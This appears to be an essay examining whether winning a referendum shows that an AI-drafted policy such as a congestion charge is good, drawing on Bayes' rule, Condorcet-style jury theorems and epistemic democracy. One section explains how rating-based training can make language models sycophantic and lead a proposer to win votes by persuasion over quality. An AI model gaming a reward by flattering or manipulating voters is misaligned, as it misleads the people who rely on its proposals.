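# Is Winning a Vote Evidence That an AI-Proposed Policy Is Good?

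## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

AI systems now draft policies that people vote on, and they can also write the arguments for those policies. Suppose a city asks such a system to design a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours. The system chooses the boundary, price and exemptions, writes the leaflet that goes to every household, and answers residents' questions online. In the referendum, 55% vote yes, and the city adopts the charge. The result may not help much to settle whether the charge is good, because a charge can win if it is well designed or if it is promoted persuasively.

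City councils have already passed laws written by a chatbot. In 2023 the council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously approved an ordinance about stolen water meters written entirely by OpenAI's ChatGPT. The councilman who proposed it told reporters that it would never have reached a vote if he had revealed its origin, according to Fox News. In December 2025 the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, which has about 20,000 people, gave ChatGPT another county's proposed rules for data centres and asked for a local version. ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the resulting ordinance, according to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). One council member, who did not know who had put it together, called it "really good work" just before the council passed it 3–0 in March 2026.

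### Authority and evidence

Kingsland's ordinance soon ran into problems with both its adoption and its content. By May the city was asking whether it should have taken further steps before adopting the ordinance, and the manager had apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight", according to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026). The ordinance also named a zoning district that the city reportedly does not have, and the city's water superintendent did not recognise one of its water fees and called another a mistake, according to Downing's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (2026). The council later rescinded the ordinance.

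According to Downing, the city had skipped a public hearing. Holding one might have fixed the procedural fault without correcting the mistaken fee, and even a flawless ordinance would still have needed a hearing. The hearing affects the ordinance's authority, which is separate from problems with its quality, such as the fee.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy says a democratic decision has authority when the people subject to it have a duty to obey it. A vote can give authority to a mediocre law. In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, the philosopher David Estlund (1997) accepts that many laws will be incorrect or unjust even under good conditions. He rejects the theory that only correct decisions are legitimate, because conscientious citizens disagree about which decisions are correct. He also rejects basing legitimacy on fairness alone, because a coin toss between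 two options is as fair as any procedure but gives nobody a strong moral reason to obey. He argues that a legitimate decision must come from a procedure that is fair and that also, on grounds every reasonable citizen could accept, finds right answers more reliably than chance or rival procedures.

In Estlund's account, then, authority is tied to evidence only through the general reliability of the procedure, so a particular decision can be binding and still wrong. Jean-Jacques Rousseau did not separate the two. In *The Social Contract*, a citizen who loses a vote learns that he was mistaken about the general will, meaning whatever is common to the wills of all citizens. Estlund thinks this demands too much, since nobody should have to surrender their moral judgment on important matters. Treating a win as evidence demands less of an outvoted resident, who might move a long way towards the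 majority's view, a little, or not at all, depending on how reliably such votes distinguish good proposals from bad ones.

### Good by what standard

Judging how well votes sort good policies from bad ones requires a standard of "good" that does not come from the vote. Philosophers call this a procedure-independent standard. Estlund requires only that the standard be logically independent of the actual procedure that produced the decision, so "what these citizens would agree on after free and reasoned discussion" qualifies. The vote itself measures approval. A policy's quality is how good it is by some procedure-independent standard, compared with the alternative on the ballot, which is usually the status quo.

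Congestion charges make a useful test of the candidate standards because several cities have tried them and researchers have measured the results.

Perhaps a policy is good if the people who live under it would choose it knowing its effects. Stockholm came unusually close to asking them. It began a trial of a congestion charge in January 2006 and held a referendum that September, after residents had seen traffic into and out of the inner city drop by about 22%. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that about two-thirds had opposed the charge before the trial, 53% voted to keep it, and about 70% supported it by 2011. The same policy would very probably have lost a referendum in 2005.

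In Eliasson's surveys, support for the charge rose in every group over those years, while beliefs about its effects changed only a little. Most of the shift therefore did not come from people discovering that the charge worked. If preferences also move for other reasons, it is not obvious which year's preferences were the informed ones, and the later figures are not necessarily the better guide.

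Economists would rather add up gains and losses in welfare, including hours saved, fees paid, and whatever the revenue buys. In the standard analysis that Eliasson sets out, the average driver loses more in fees than he gains in time, but the revenue is more than enough to compensate him. A charge can therefore raise total welfare and still lose a vote, if there are many drivers and they doubt that the city will spend the money on them. A charge that lowers total welfare can also win, because every ballot counts equally, however much the voter stands to gain or lose.

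Welfare is also hard to measure. New York began charging drivers to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street in January 2025. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) estimates that traffic in the zone fell by 40%, but the margin of error is so wide that the paper's rough welfare calculation spans a large range. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (Joseph, Gibbs and colleagues, 2026) uses mobile phone data to count visits to shops, restaurants and other places. Compared with areas 5 to 15 kilometres away, visits in Manhattan seemed to have fallen by 6.46%. But many people in those areas travel to Manhattan, and some of the trips that the toll deterred went to those areas instead. When the researchers used comparison areas with few travel links to Manhattan, they found no significant fall.

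Their results also matter to anyone who judges policies by justice or the common good. Visits to Manhattan from lower-income neighbourhoods fell by 4.31%, while visits from higher-income ones did not change. A charge could raise total welfare and still fail a standard that gives priority to the poor. But the Stockholm studies that Eliasson cites found no regressive effect, so not every charge burdens the poor more.

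The same win can be strong evidence by one standard and weak by another. Stockholm's 53% vote for the charge is good evidence of what the city's voters wanted that September. It is weaker evidence about welfare across the region, which includes commuters who couldn't vote in the city. Some surrounding municipalities also held referendums, and the combined vote went against the charge, though the only surrounding municipalities that voted were ones where polls already showed a majority against it. The city's result is weaker still as evidence about justice, unless voters were judging whether the charge was just rather than how it would affect their drive to work.

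*Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* (Peter 2008) defends an account of democratic legitimacy that needs no independent standard, and *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges* (Schwartzberg 2015) sketches a "judgment democracy" that does not rely on one either. A person can accept either view of legitimacy and still believe that some laws are better than others. But someone who holds that a good policy is simply whatever the majority picks cannot ask whether a win is evidence of quality, because on that view every winning policy is good by definition.

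### How far a win should move belief

For everyone else, the strength of the evidence depends on how often good policies win compared with how often bad ones do. The likelihood ratio is the first rate divided by the second.

likelihood ratio = P(win | policy is good) ÷ P(win | policy is bad)

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, then multiplies the odds that the policy is good by this ratio. Suppose good policies win 70% of votes and bad ones 30%, so the ratio is about 2.3. If 100 good and 100 bad proposals go to a vote, 70 good ones and 30 bad ones win. A win should therefore raise an observer's confidence that a policy is good from 50% to 70%. The starting probability matters a great deal, though. If only one proposal in ten is good, the same win raises the probability from 10% to about 21%.

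A coin toss picks good and bad options equally often, so its ratio is exactly 1 and a win is no evidence that the option is good. A vote's ratio can be close to 1 even when good policies nearly always win, if bad policies win nearly as often. The percentages below are illustrative, and each row starts from even odds that the policy is good.

| Good policies win | Bad policies win | Likelihood ratio of a win | Chance the policy is good after a win | Chance the policy is good after a loss |
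|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 64% | 17% |
| 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |
| 90% | 30% | 3.0 | 75% | 13% |

In the second row, a campaigner raises every proposal's chance of winning by twenty percentage points from the first row, whether the proposal is good or bad. A win is then weaker evidence that a policy is good, and a loss is stronger evidence that it is bad. In the third row, the campaigner is so effective that almost anything passes, so a win is almost no evidence that a policy is good. In the last row, the campaign helps only the good policies.

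Such percentages might come from theory as well as experiment. In Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majorities, they follow from assumptions about how reliable each voter is and how independent the voters' errors are.

### Two routes to more votes

The proposer is the person or AI system that puts a policy forward. It can win more votes by improving the policy, such as by cutting the fee at night or spending the revenue on buses. It can also improve the pitch, which is everything voters hear about the proposal, including its wording. The proposer does not always control all of the pitch. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported that some voters were asking chatbots to research their ballots, and even to decide their votes, before the 2026 American midterm elections. Voters might therefore hear part of the case for an AI-drafted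 charge from a different company's model, or from the same model that drafted it.

A more persuasive pitch doesn't always make the vote a worse guide to quality. If the city earmarks the revenue for a new metro line, that changes the policy, and telling drivers about it changes the pitch by giving them a fact they need. Pitches like that tend to push votes towards the last row of the table, because a bad policy gains less when people know the facts.

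Persuasion is any change in a person's view that a message causes, whether or not the message is accurate, so the fact that a proposer persuaded people is not in itself a reason to dismiss a win. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning, such as a leaflet that reports a made-up fall in childhood asthma.

A framing effect is a change in choice that comes from describing the same options differently. Eliasson suggests that if the Stockholm scheme is called a "road toll", people may judge it by their attitudes to tolls and taxes, but if it is called an "environmental charge", they may judge it by their attitudes to the environment. Both names can be accurate, and the choice between them doesn't change what drivers pay. People will disagree about whether choosing the more popular name is manipulation. But if the name alone adds five percentage points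 to the vote share, it could do so as easily for a badly designed charge as for a good one, so those points would not be evidence that the charge is good.

### How a model learns from ratings

An AI proposer can come to favour one route over the other without anyone having intended it, and the reason lies in how developers train it. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts by learning to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. At that stage it can continue a policy paper convincingly but is unreliable at doing what a user asks. Developers then show people pairs of its answers and ask which is better. From many such choices they build a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. In the usual version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

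P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means about a 73% chance. The next step is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Developers often add a penalty to keep the language model from changing too much from its starting version. The same procedure works with other scores, such as whether a program passes its tests, whether a judge accepts an argument, or what share of a panel votes for a proposal.

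A score built from ratings measures what raters approve of, which may not be what is true or good. Language models tend to be sycophantic, meaning they favour views the user may share even when those views are untrue. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, trace this to human feedback that rewards replies echoing the user's opinions. They also describe an experiment in which members of a group each wrote down their views in private, and researchers trained language models to write collective statements that the group would endorse as strongly as possible. People preferred these statements to ones written by humans, perhaps because the models captured the group's views better, worded them more agreeably, or both.

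If an AI is optimised too hard for a score, the score can stop tracking what it was meant to measure. This is called over-optimisation. Even when this doesn't happen, a score made of votes doesn't measure how the votes were won. If a city trained its AI proposer on residents' ballots, a fairer fee and a catchier leaflet would earn the same reward if they won the same number of votes.

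## When jury theorems make a majority evidence of the truth

Jury theorems are mathematical results about how often a majority picks the better of two options, so they can supply the two rates in the likelihood ratio. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first one in 1785. Pierre-Simon Laplace proved it formally in 1812, and it was then forgotten until Duncan Black rediscovered it in the twentieth century, according to *Epistemic Democracy with defensible premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2011).

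### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet considered a group that votes by simple majority between two options, one of which is correct by a standard that doesn't depend on the vote. For the congestion charge, "yes" is correct if the charge is good and "no" is correct if it is bad. His theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, called the voter's competence, and that p is above one half. It also assumes that the votes are independent, which means that once we know the true answer, knowing one voter's choice doesn't help us predict another's. If both assumptions hold, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its probability of being correct approaches 1.

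The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares such voters to repeated tosses of a coin that is weighted towards the truth. If the coin lands on the right answer 55% of the time, the share of right answers settles near 55% as the tosses pile up. The majority is wrong only when that share falls below 50%. With 101 voters the share typically strays from 55% by about five percentage points, so this happens fairly often. With 1,001 voters it typically strays by only 1.6 points, and a five-point shortfall is very rare. The exact probability, for an odd number of voters n, is

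P(majority is right) = the sum, over every k above n/2, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. The table gives some values, with the likelihood ratio of a bare win in the last column.

| Competence | Voters | Chance that the majority is right | Likelihood ratio of a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 101 | 84% | 5.4 |
| 0.55 | 1,001 | over 99.9% | over 1,000 |
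| 0.51 | 10,001 | 98% | 43 |
| 0.49 | 10,001 | 2% | 0.02 |

Voter competence differs by two percentage points between the last two rows. Increasing the number of voters amplifies whatever lean they have, so when each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, the majority of a large electorate is almost always wrong, and its approval is strong evidence against a policy.

The theorem does not establish whether voters' competence is above or below one half. Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, treats each voter's competence as unknown and draws it separately from a distribution centred on one half. He proves that the majority then almost surely fails to converge on the right answer. Roughly, competent and incompetent voters balance out as the electorate grows, leaving no shared tendency for the majority vote to amplify. Applying the theorem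 therefore requires some evidence that these voters tend to be right on this kind of question.

The voters must also be trying to answer the same question. In 2016 British voters decided whether their country "should" remain in the European Union. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, point out that asking which option people "prefer" suggests a survey of preferences, while asking which is "better for the UK" seems to ask about a fact. A driver who votes on what the charge would cost him isn't judging the city's welfare. Dietrich and Spiekermann add that, under plausible conditions, large groups can still identify what most of their members really prefer.

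### What a margin of votes is worth

An observer who knows the count can do better than one who knows only who won. Suppose v people vote yes and n − v vote no. If the policy is good, the probability of that count is C(n, v) × p^v × (1 − p)^(n − v). If the policy is bad, p and 1 − p change places. Dividing the first by the second cancels most of the terms and leaves

likelihood ratio = (p ÷ (1 − p))^m

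where m is the number of yes votes minus the number of no votes. Each no vote cancels one yes vote, and every yes vote left over multiplies the odds that the policy is good by p ÷ (1 − p). The size of the electorate drops out, and so does the percentage. Ten votes to none is exactly as strong as 1,005 to 995. List, in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (2002), attributes the underlying formula to Condorcet.

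At p = 0.51, barely better than a coin toss, a margin of 100 votes gives a ratio of about 55 to 1. An observer who began at even odds should now be 98% sure that the policy is good. In a city with 100,000 voters, a margin of 100 means a result of 50,050 to 49,950, close enough for a recount. If the same city votes 55% to 45%, the margin is 10,000 and the ratio is a number with 174 digits.

Nobody should be that sure about a congestion charge because it won 55% of the vote. The formula can go badly wrong. Stockholm's charge would probably have lost a referendum in 2005, but it won one in 2006. By the formula, the loss would have been near-proof that the charge was bad, and the win was near-proof that it was good.

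The algebra is right, so the problem must be in the assumptions. The formula assumes that voters are equally good at recognising good policies and bad ones, which is easy to miss. List shows that the result about margins need not hold without this symmetry. Suppose that good charges win 60% of the vote on average and bad ones win 50%. A yes vote then multiplies the odds that the charge is good by 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2, and a no vote multiplies them by 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Among 101 voters, a win by 51 to 50 multiplies the odds by about 0.16. The charge has won, but the result is evidence against it, because bad charges usually get about half the vote. The result is evidence for the charge only if more than about 55% vote yes.

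That correction changes the threshold at which a result counts as evidence that the policy is good. It doesn't address the 174-digit ratio, because in a large electorate the ratio is still astronomical on either side of the new threshold. Ratios this extreme come from treating each ballot as independent evidence.

### When everyone reads the same leaflet

Votes in a secret ballot may not be independent, even though no one can copy a neighbour's vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that votes can have a common cause even if they don't influence each other. For example, two residents who have never met may both read the city's leaflet about the charge. If it misleads one of them, it has probably misled the other.

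Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, built this problem into the theorem. They drew the causes of the votes as a diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing affects the probability of the next. Condorcet's version has one step:

truth → each vote

Theirs has two:

truth → shared body of evidence → each vote

In Condorcet's model, every new juror brings new evidence, as if each had inspected the crime scene from a different angle. Real jurors sit through the same trial. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene, a thirteenth juror will find the hair as damning as the first twelve did. Dietrich and List treat everything about the case that reaches the whole jury as evidence, including the defendant's manner in court and the jury's own discussion. Jurors may still disagree, but only because they interpret the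 same material differently.

Dietrich and List imagine an ideal reader who doesn't know the truth but interprets the evidence as well as possible. The evidence is misleading when even this reader reaches the wrong answer. Dietrich and List assume that the truth affects votes only through the evidence, that votes are independent once the evidence is fixed, and that each voter is more likely than not to agree with the ideal reader.

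Dietrich and List prove that, as the number of voters grows, the probability of a correct majority converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the policy is good, this is the probability s₁ that the evidence points to yes; if the policy is bad, it is the probability s₀ that the evidence points to no.

The proof first holds the evidence fixed. The votes are then independent, and each voter has a better than even chance of agreeing with the ideal reader, so Condorcet's reasoning applies and the majority of a large group almost certainly reaches the ideal reader's answer. This holds for every possible body of evidence, so it also holds when averaged over all of them. In the limit, the majority is therefore right exactly when the ideal reader is right. Adding voters corrects for individual mistakes in reading the evidence, but not for evidence that is itself misleading.

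Now suppose that an AI system drafts the congestion charge and writes the leaflet, and that the leaflet is all the voters have to go on. Suppose too that it points the right way with probability 0.7, whether the charge is good or bad. If each voter agrees with the ideal reader with the same probability p, Dietrich and List's formulas give the likelihood ratio of a margin of m votes as

likelihood ratio = (s₁ × k^m + 1 − s₁) ÷ ((1 − s₀) × k^m + s₀), where k = p ÷ (1 − p)

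As the margin grows, k^m dominates the other terms and the ratio levels off at s₁ ÷ (1 − s₀), which here is 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. The table compares the two models at p = 0.55.

| Margin in votes | Ratio if votes are independent | Ratio if everyone relies on one leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 55 | 2.3 |
| 100 | over 500 million | 2.3 |

Nearly all of the gain in confidence comes from the first 20 votes of the margin. Even a unanimous electorate of millions would raise an observer's confidence only from 50% to 70%. Dietrich and List make the same point about criminal trials. If conviction requires 95% confidence in the defendant's guilt, even a unanimous jury of ten million may not be enough. Starting from even odds, and with evidence equally reliable whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, the evidence would have to be sound 95% of the time.

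The two probabilities need not be equal, and a proposer who writes the evidence has a motive to make it favor yes whether the charge is good or bad. The cap of 2.3 is also generous because it assumes that voters interpret the leaflet fairly well. The ideal reader knows how likely such a leaflet would be if the charge were bad, and discounts it accordingly. If most residents miss a flaw that this reader would catch, a larger electorate is more likely to miss it. In Kingsland, a council with thirty more members who knew no more than the three who voted would probably also have passed the faulty ordinance.

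Under Dietrich and List's first assumption, the truth affects votes only through the leaflet. So someone who evaluates an AI's proposal and understands the leaflet as well as the ideal reader learns nothing more from the count; for them, the likelihood ratio of any result is 1. The vote is then informative only to people who haven't seen the evidence or can't judge it well themselves.

Voters usually have other sources. During Stockholm's trial, residents could see the traffic for themselves, and no leaflet writer controlled what they saw. Evidence that reached each voter independently would lift the cap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as perhaps the only case in which huge groups could become infallible, and gives the example of doctors who each run their own test on the same patient. But it finds the necessary independence implausible, because separate observations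 also have common causes. If roadworks elsewhere kept cars away during a trial, thousands of residents could each see the quieter streets and wrongly credit the charge.

### Opinion leaders and correlated votes

Votes can also be correlated because voters follow the same leaders or ideas. Estlund (1994) wrote about opinion leaders who sway other voters, and Krishna Ladha (1992) studied electorates in which a lack of free speech leaves votes dependent on a few dominant schools of thought. Dietrich and List contrast their model with these earlier ones, in which each vote also depends partly on the truth directly. If the correlation between votes in the earlier models is weak enough, the probability that the majority is right still approaches 1 as the electorate grows, but more slowly than if the votes were independent.

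The "weak enough" condition is demanding. Suppose 100 voters are each right 55% of the time when they judge for themselves, but ten of them copy a leader who is wrong. The other 90 split, on average, 49.5 to 40.5 in favour of the right answer, so the ten copied votes make the wrong answer win by 50.5 to 49.5. More generally, if each voter copies the leader with some fixed probability, Dietrich and Spiekermann give the critical value of that probability as 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the chance that a voter judging alone is right. The critical value is about 9% when p is 0.55 and 29% when p is 0.7. Above it, a very large electorate is right when the leader is right and wrong when the leader is wrong, so a win is no stronger evidence than the leader's own opinion. If the leader is also right 55% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2.

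*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates copying into correlation, which is 0 for unrelated votes and 1 for votes that always agree. When the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the probability of copying. At a competence of 0.55, the critical correlation is therefore less than 0.01, which means that a correlation that looks negligible between any two voters can be enough to make Condorcet's conclusion fail for the whole electorate.

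A chatbot can also be an opinion leader, and some American voters already ask chatbots how to vote. If residents are right 55% of the time and one in ten votes as the same chatbot advises, the chatbot's advice could decide the referendum. If the chatbot is right nine times in ten, a win then has a likelihood ratio of 9. That is useful evidence, but an observer could have got it by asking the chatbot.

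### Competence or independence

We may be able to restore independence by taking as given the leaflet, the news and the opinion leader's advice, which make the votes move together. Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that doing so undermines the theorem's other assumption, that voters are competent.

If we hold fixed the leaflet and everything else that voters share in a particular referendum, their votes are independent. Whether each voter is more likely than not to be right then depends on whether the leaflet misleads. An observer may see that the leaflet makes a powerful case for yes and predict that nearly everyone will vote yes. Voters' competence is then close to 1 if the charge is good and close to 0 if it is bad. The observer can't tell which without already knowing whether the charge is good, which is what they consulted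 the vote to find out.

We could instead treat the referendum as one drawn at random from a large class, such as all votes on road charges. Dietrich thinks it is then reasonable to assume competence. Most problems presumably aren't misleading, and a voter who noticed that he was usually wrong could improve by reversing his judgments. But independence fails. Suppose we learn that a charge is good, and that 99 of the first 100 ballots went against it. We would infer that something had misled those voters and expect the next ballot to go against it too. If the votes were independent, we could learn nothing about the next ballot from the first 100.

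The mistake is to defend competence by considering votes in general, then defend independence by considering only this vote. It would be easy to make about an AI proposal. Someone might reason that voters usually see through bad policies and that millions of them voted separately, and think this justifies the 174 digits. The claim that voters usually see through bad policies is also weaker for AI-written proposals than for familiar ones, because people have had little time to learn how often arguments for AI-written proposals mislead.

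*Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) restores the independence of the votes by holding fixed the true answer and every common cause of the votes, together called the decision problem. Some common causes are evidence, like the leaflet. Others, like the weather on polling day, have no bearing on the answer but can still push many voters the same way. Given the decision problem, the votes are independent as long as voters don't influence each other and their opinions and private information don't help to bring about the fact they are judging. Competence then varies from problem to problem. It is above one half on "easy" problems, where the shared circumstances favour the truth, and below one half on "hard" ones, where they mislead.

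A majority can be unreliable even when voters are right more often than wrong on average. In an example from their 2011 talk, Dietrich and Spiekermann suppose that economists are right 99% of the time on easy problems and 49% of the time on hard ones, and that the two kinds are equally common. Each economist is right 74% of the time overall, and a small group does about as well. A very large group solves every easy problem and fails every hard one, so it is right only half the time. A group of 10,001 economists is right about 51% of the time, because its majority is right on only 2% of the hard problems.

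To rule this out, Dietrich and Spiekermann assume that competence is high at least as often as it is correspondingly low. For example, it must be 0.6 at least as often as it is 0.4. Larger groups then do better than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off at the proportion of problems that are easy, plus half the proportion on which voters are as likely to be right as wrong. Deliberation can raise that ceiling by making more problems easy. Dietrich reports that a 1993 model by Ladha has a similar result. It replaces independence with the assumption that an observer cannot tell the voters apart. Majorities are then more reliable than individuals, but except in extreme cases their reliability does not approach certainty.

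Someone judging a referendum therefore most needs to know the proportion of such votes in which the shared circumstances favour the truth. If that is 70% for good and bad proposals alike, a win in a large electorate has a ratio of about 2.3, the same as with the single leaflet. Turnout and the size of the majority add almost no evidence once the electorate is large.

### Voters who consult several AI advisers

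A voter who distrusts the city's leaflet can ask three chatbots and go with the majority. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, apply the theorem to such panels. They restrict it to questions with a true answer, such as whether two drugs interact, and treat questions about a policy's fairness as typically outside it. For the congestion charge, a panel might settle whether traffic will fall, but not whether the charge is just.

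Suppose each of three chatbots is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong only 2.7% of the time, and a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time. If they always make the same errors, all three are wrong 30% of the time, and their unanimous answer is right 70% of the time, no better than one chatbot's. Three matching answers look the same to the voter in both cases. Real panels presumably fall between the two, because different models share training data and ancestry. In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, panels with correlated errors gave unanimous wrong answers more often than panels with independent errors.

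People are not good at allowing for correlated evidence. Sasahara and colleagues cite 2026 experiments by Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas in which individuals and small groups struggled with potentially misleading evidence and often treated correlated signals as independent.

Disagreement among advisers can be reassuring. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that among 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases. If a panel splits less often than independent advisers would, its members may be making the same errors, although the comparison first has to allow for easy questions and for advisers of unequal accuracy. Even when advisers are independent, the margin matters. With 14 such advisers, each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall but only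 84% of the time when it wins by eight to six.

Asking one chatbot the same question many times does not solve the problem. If the wording and settings stay the same, the answers can be strictly independent draws, but the chance that each is correct on that particular question may be below one half. More draws then make the majority more likely to be wrong. Dietrich found the same difficulty in a single fixed referendum, where the independence assumption is justified but nobody can tell whether the competence assumption holds.

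Shared AI advice can make every voter more reliable but the majority less reliable. Suppose everyone in the city consults the same few models and votes as they advise, and the models' joint advice is right 90% of the time. Each resident now votes correctly far more often than someone with a competence of 0.55, but they all make the same mistakes, so the likelihood ratio of a win cannot exceed 9. If just 1,001 residents had voted independently with a competence of 0.55, the ratio would have been over 1,000.

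## Epistemic arguments for democracy beyond counting votes

In jury theorems, the knowledge behind a good decision comes from counting votes. Epistemic democrats, philosophers who defend democracy as a way to reach good decisions, also point to public discussion, the variety of people who take part, and the chance to correct mistakes later. When one AI system drafts a policy and voters can only accept or reject it, some of these sources may contribute much less knowledge than they do in ordinary politics.

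### Votes as judgments

The modern debate grew out of a dispute about whether a popular will exists. The political scientist William Riker argued that elections cannot reveal one, because different fair voting rules can pick different winners from the same preferences. Joshua Cohen replied in "An Epistemic Conception of Democracy" (1986). According to Schwartzberg, Cohen, who had been working on Rousseau, granted that Riker might be right about a general will that is purely a product of the voting procedure.

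Cohen's alternative, epistemic populism, begins with a standard of the common good that does not depend on the vote. A vote expresses a belief about which policy meets that standard, so a driver who votes yes claims that the charge is good for the city, even if it costs him money. Citizens also revise their beliefs when they learn what others think, because other people's beliefs are evidence.

That last step can go wrong when everyone has heard the same pitch. Suppose a poll before the referendum finds 60% support for the charge, and an undecided resident takes this as a sign that her neighbours have seen merits in it. If the leaflet persuaded them and she has read it too, she is counting its arguments twice.

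Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) compares democracy to a jury trial. A verdict can bind even people who think it wrong, and a vote can likewise bind outvoted citizens who still disagree. The verdict binds partly because trials do better than chance, for reasons acceptable to every qualified point of view (roughly, every view that isn't unreasonable).

A procedure can be better than chance and still provide only weak evidence that a winning proposal is good. If it is right 55% of the time about good and bad proposals alike, a win has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and raises an observer's confidence that the proposal is good from 50% to 55%. Estlund judges democracy's reliability especially by how well it avoids disasters such as famine and war. A procedure that avoids famine may well do better than chance on other questions, but an observer still wouldn't know how good it is at pricing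 a congestion charge.

Sean Ingham, a political theorist, objects that even a modest edge over chance would prove too much, because repeating the procedure often enough should then settle questions on which reasonable people have disagreed for centuries. With 55% reliability, ten wins in a row would be 7.4 times as likely if the policy were good as if it were bad. But this calculation assumes that the errors in each round are independent. If a city held the same referendum ten times with the same leaflet, the results would mostly reflect the leaflet's influence on voters each time.

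### Whether voters' errors cancel out

A popular defence of counting votes, sometimes called the miracle of aggregation, is that the majority can be right even if most voters know almost nothing. Suppose that 1,000 of a city's 100,000 voters understand the congestion charge and vote correctly, while the other 99,000 in effect toss coins. The coin-tossers split almost evenly, so the informed 1% swing the majority to the correct side about 99.9% of the time.

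The economist Bryan Caplan challenged the coin-tossing assumption in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). He used a 1996 survey in which 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists answered the same questions about the economy. The public was far more likely than the economists to blame foreign aid, immigration and layoffs for economic trouble. Much of the gap remained after Caplan adjusted for differences such as income, job security and ideology. He concluded that voters' errors tend to be in the same direction, so they add up instead of cancelling out.

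His measure treats the economists' adjusted answers as correct, which critics dispute, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that. If the 99,000 uninformed voters lean the wrong way by just one percentage point, 51 to 49, they outvote the informed 1,000, and the majority is wrong about 99.9% of the time. With a lean of about half a point, the majority is as likely to be wrong as right. A proposer can therefore get a bad charge passed by slightly swaying the uninformed voters, without fooling the people who understand it.

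A voter bias is less of a problem when observers know about it, because they can allow for it. If voters generally dislike paying for roads, a win for a road charge is stronger evidence in its favor than a win for a new park would be for the park. This correction works for old, stable prejudices such as those Caplan describes, but it works badly when the bias comes from a pitch written for one particular vote, because there is no record from which to estimate its size.

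The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that voters are biased as well as ignorant. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he sorts citizens into "hobbits", who ignore politics, "hooligans", who follow it like sports fans, and "vulcans", who weigh the evidence calmly. Almost no one is a vulcan. One vote almost never changes a result, so most people have little reason to study the issues or question their own side. Brennan expects discussion among hooligans to make matters worse. He considers forms of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, including extra votes for people who pass an exam.

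One answer is that voters can choose well without knowing much. In 1988 Californians faced five competing ballot measures on insurance. The political scientist Arthur Lupia found that voters who knew little about the measures, but knew where the insurance industry stood, voted much like well-informed voters. The shortcut works because people have a fair idea of what insurers want. Few voters would know what an AI's proposals tend to favour, and the councillors in Porto Alegre didn't even know a chatbot had written their ordinance.

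Estlund argues instead that knowing better does not entitle anyone to rule. His argument concerns authority and leaves open how much winning a vote shows about a policy's quality. Crooked Timber's *No-Bullshit Democracy* (2023) calls the exchange between sceptics and epistemic democrats largely unproductive. This criticism has some merit. Voters' general wisdom matters less here than whether a particular vote gave them a way to find out what was wrong with the proposal.

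The political theorist Hélène Landemore thinks discussion provides an epistemic argument for democracy. In her model, discussion weeds out most bad information and bad reasoning before anyone votes, so she sees no reason to exclude the ignorant. She wrote in reply to Brennan that another uninformed voice "will not pollute the outcome" and at worst will slow things down.

### The Hong-Page theorem

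Landemore bases her case on cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people see and approach problems. She argues that nobody can predict which problems a society will face or pick the right experts in advance, so including everyone is the easiest way to get a wide range of approaches. She relies on a theorem from Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) to show that this range can matter more than individual skill.

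The Hong-Page theorem concerns a search for the best of many options. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example that can be adapted to four designs for a congestion charge. An economist and a bus driver each try to improve any design they are given.

| Design | Value | The economist turns it into | The bus driver turns it into |
|---|---|---|---|
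| A | 25 | B | A (stuck) |
| B | 50 | B (stuck) | C |
| C | 75 | D | C (stuck) |
| D | 100 | D | D |

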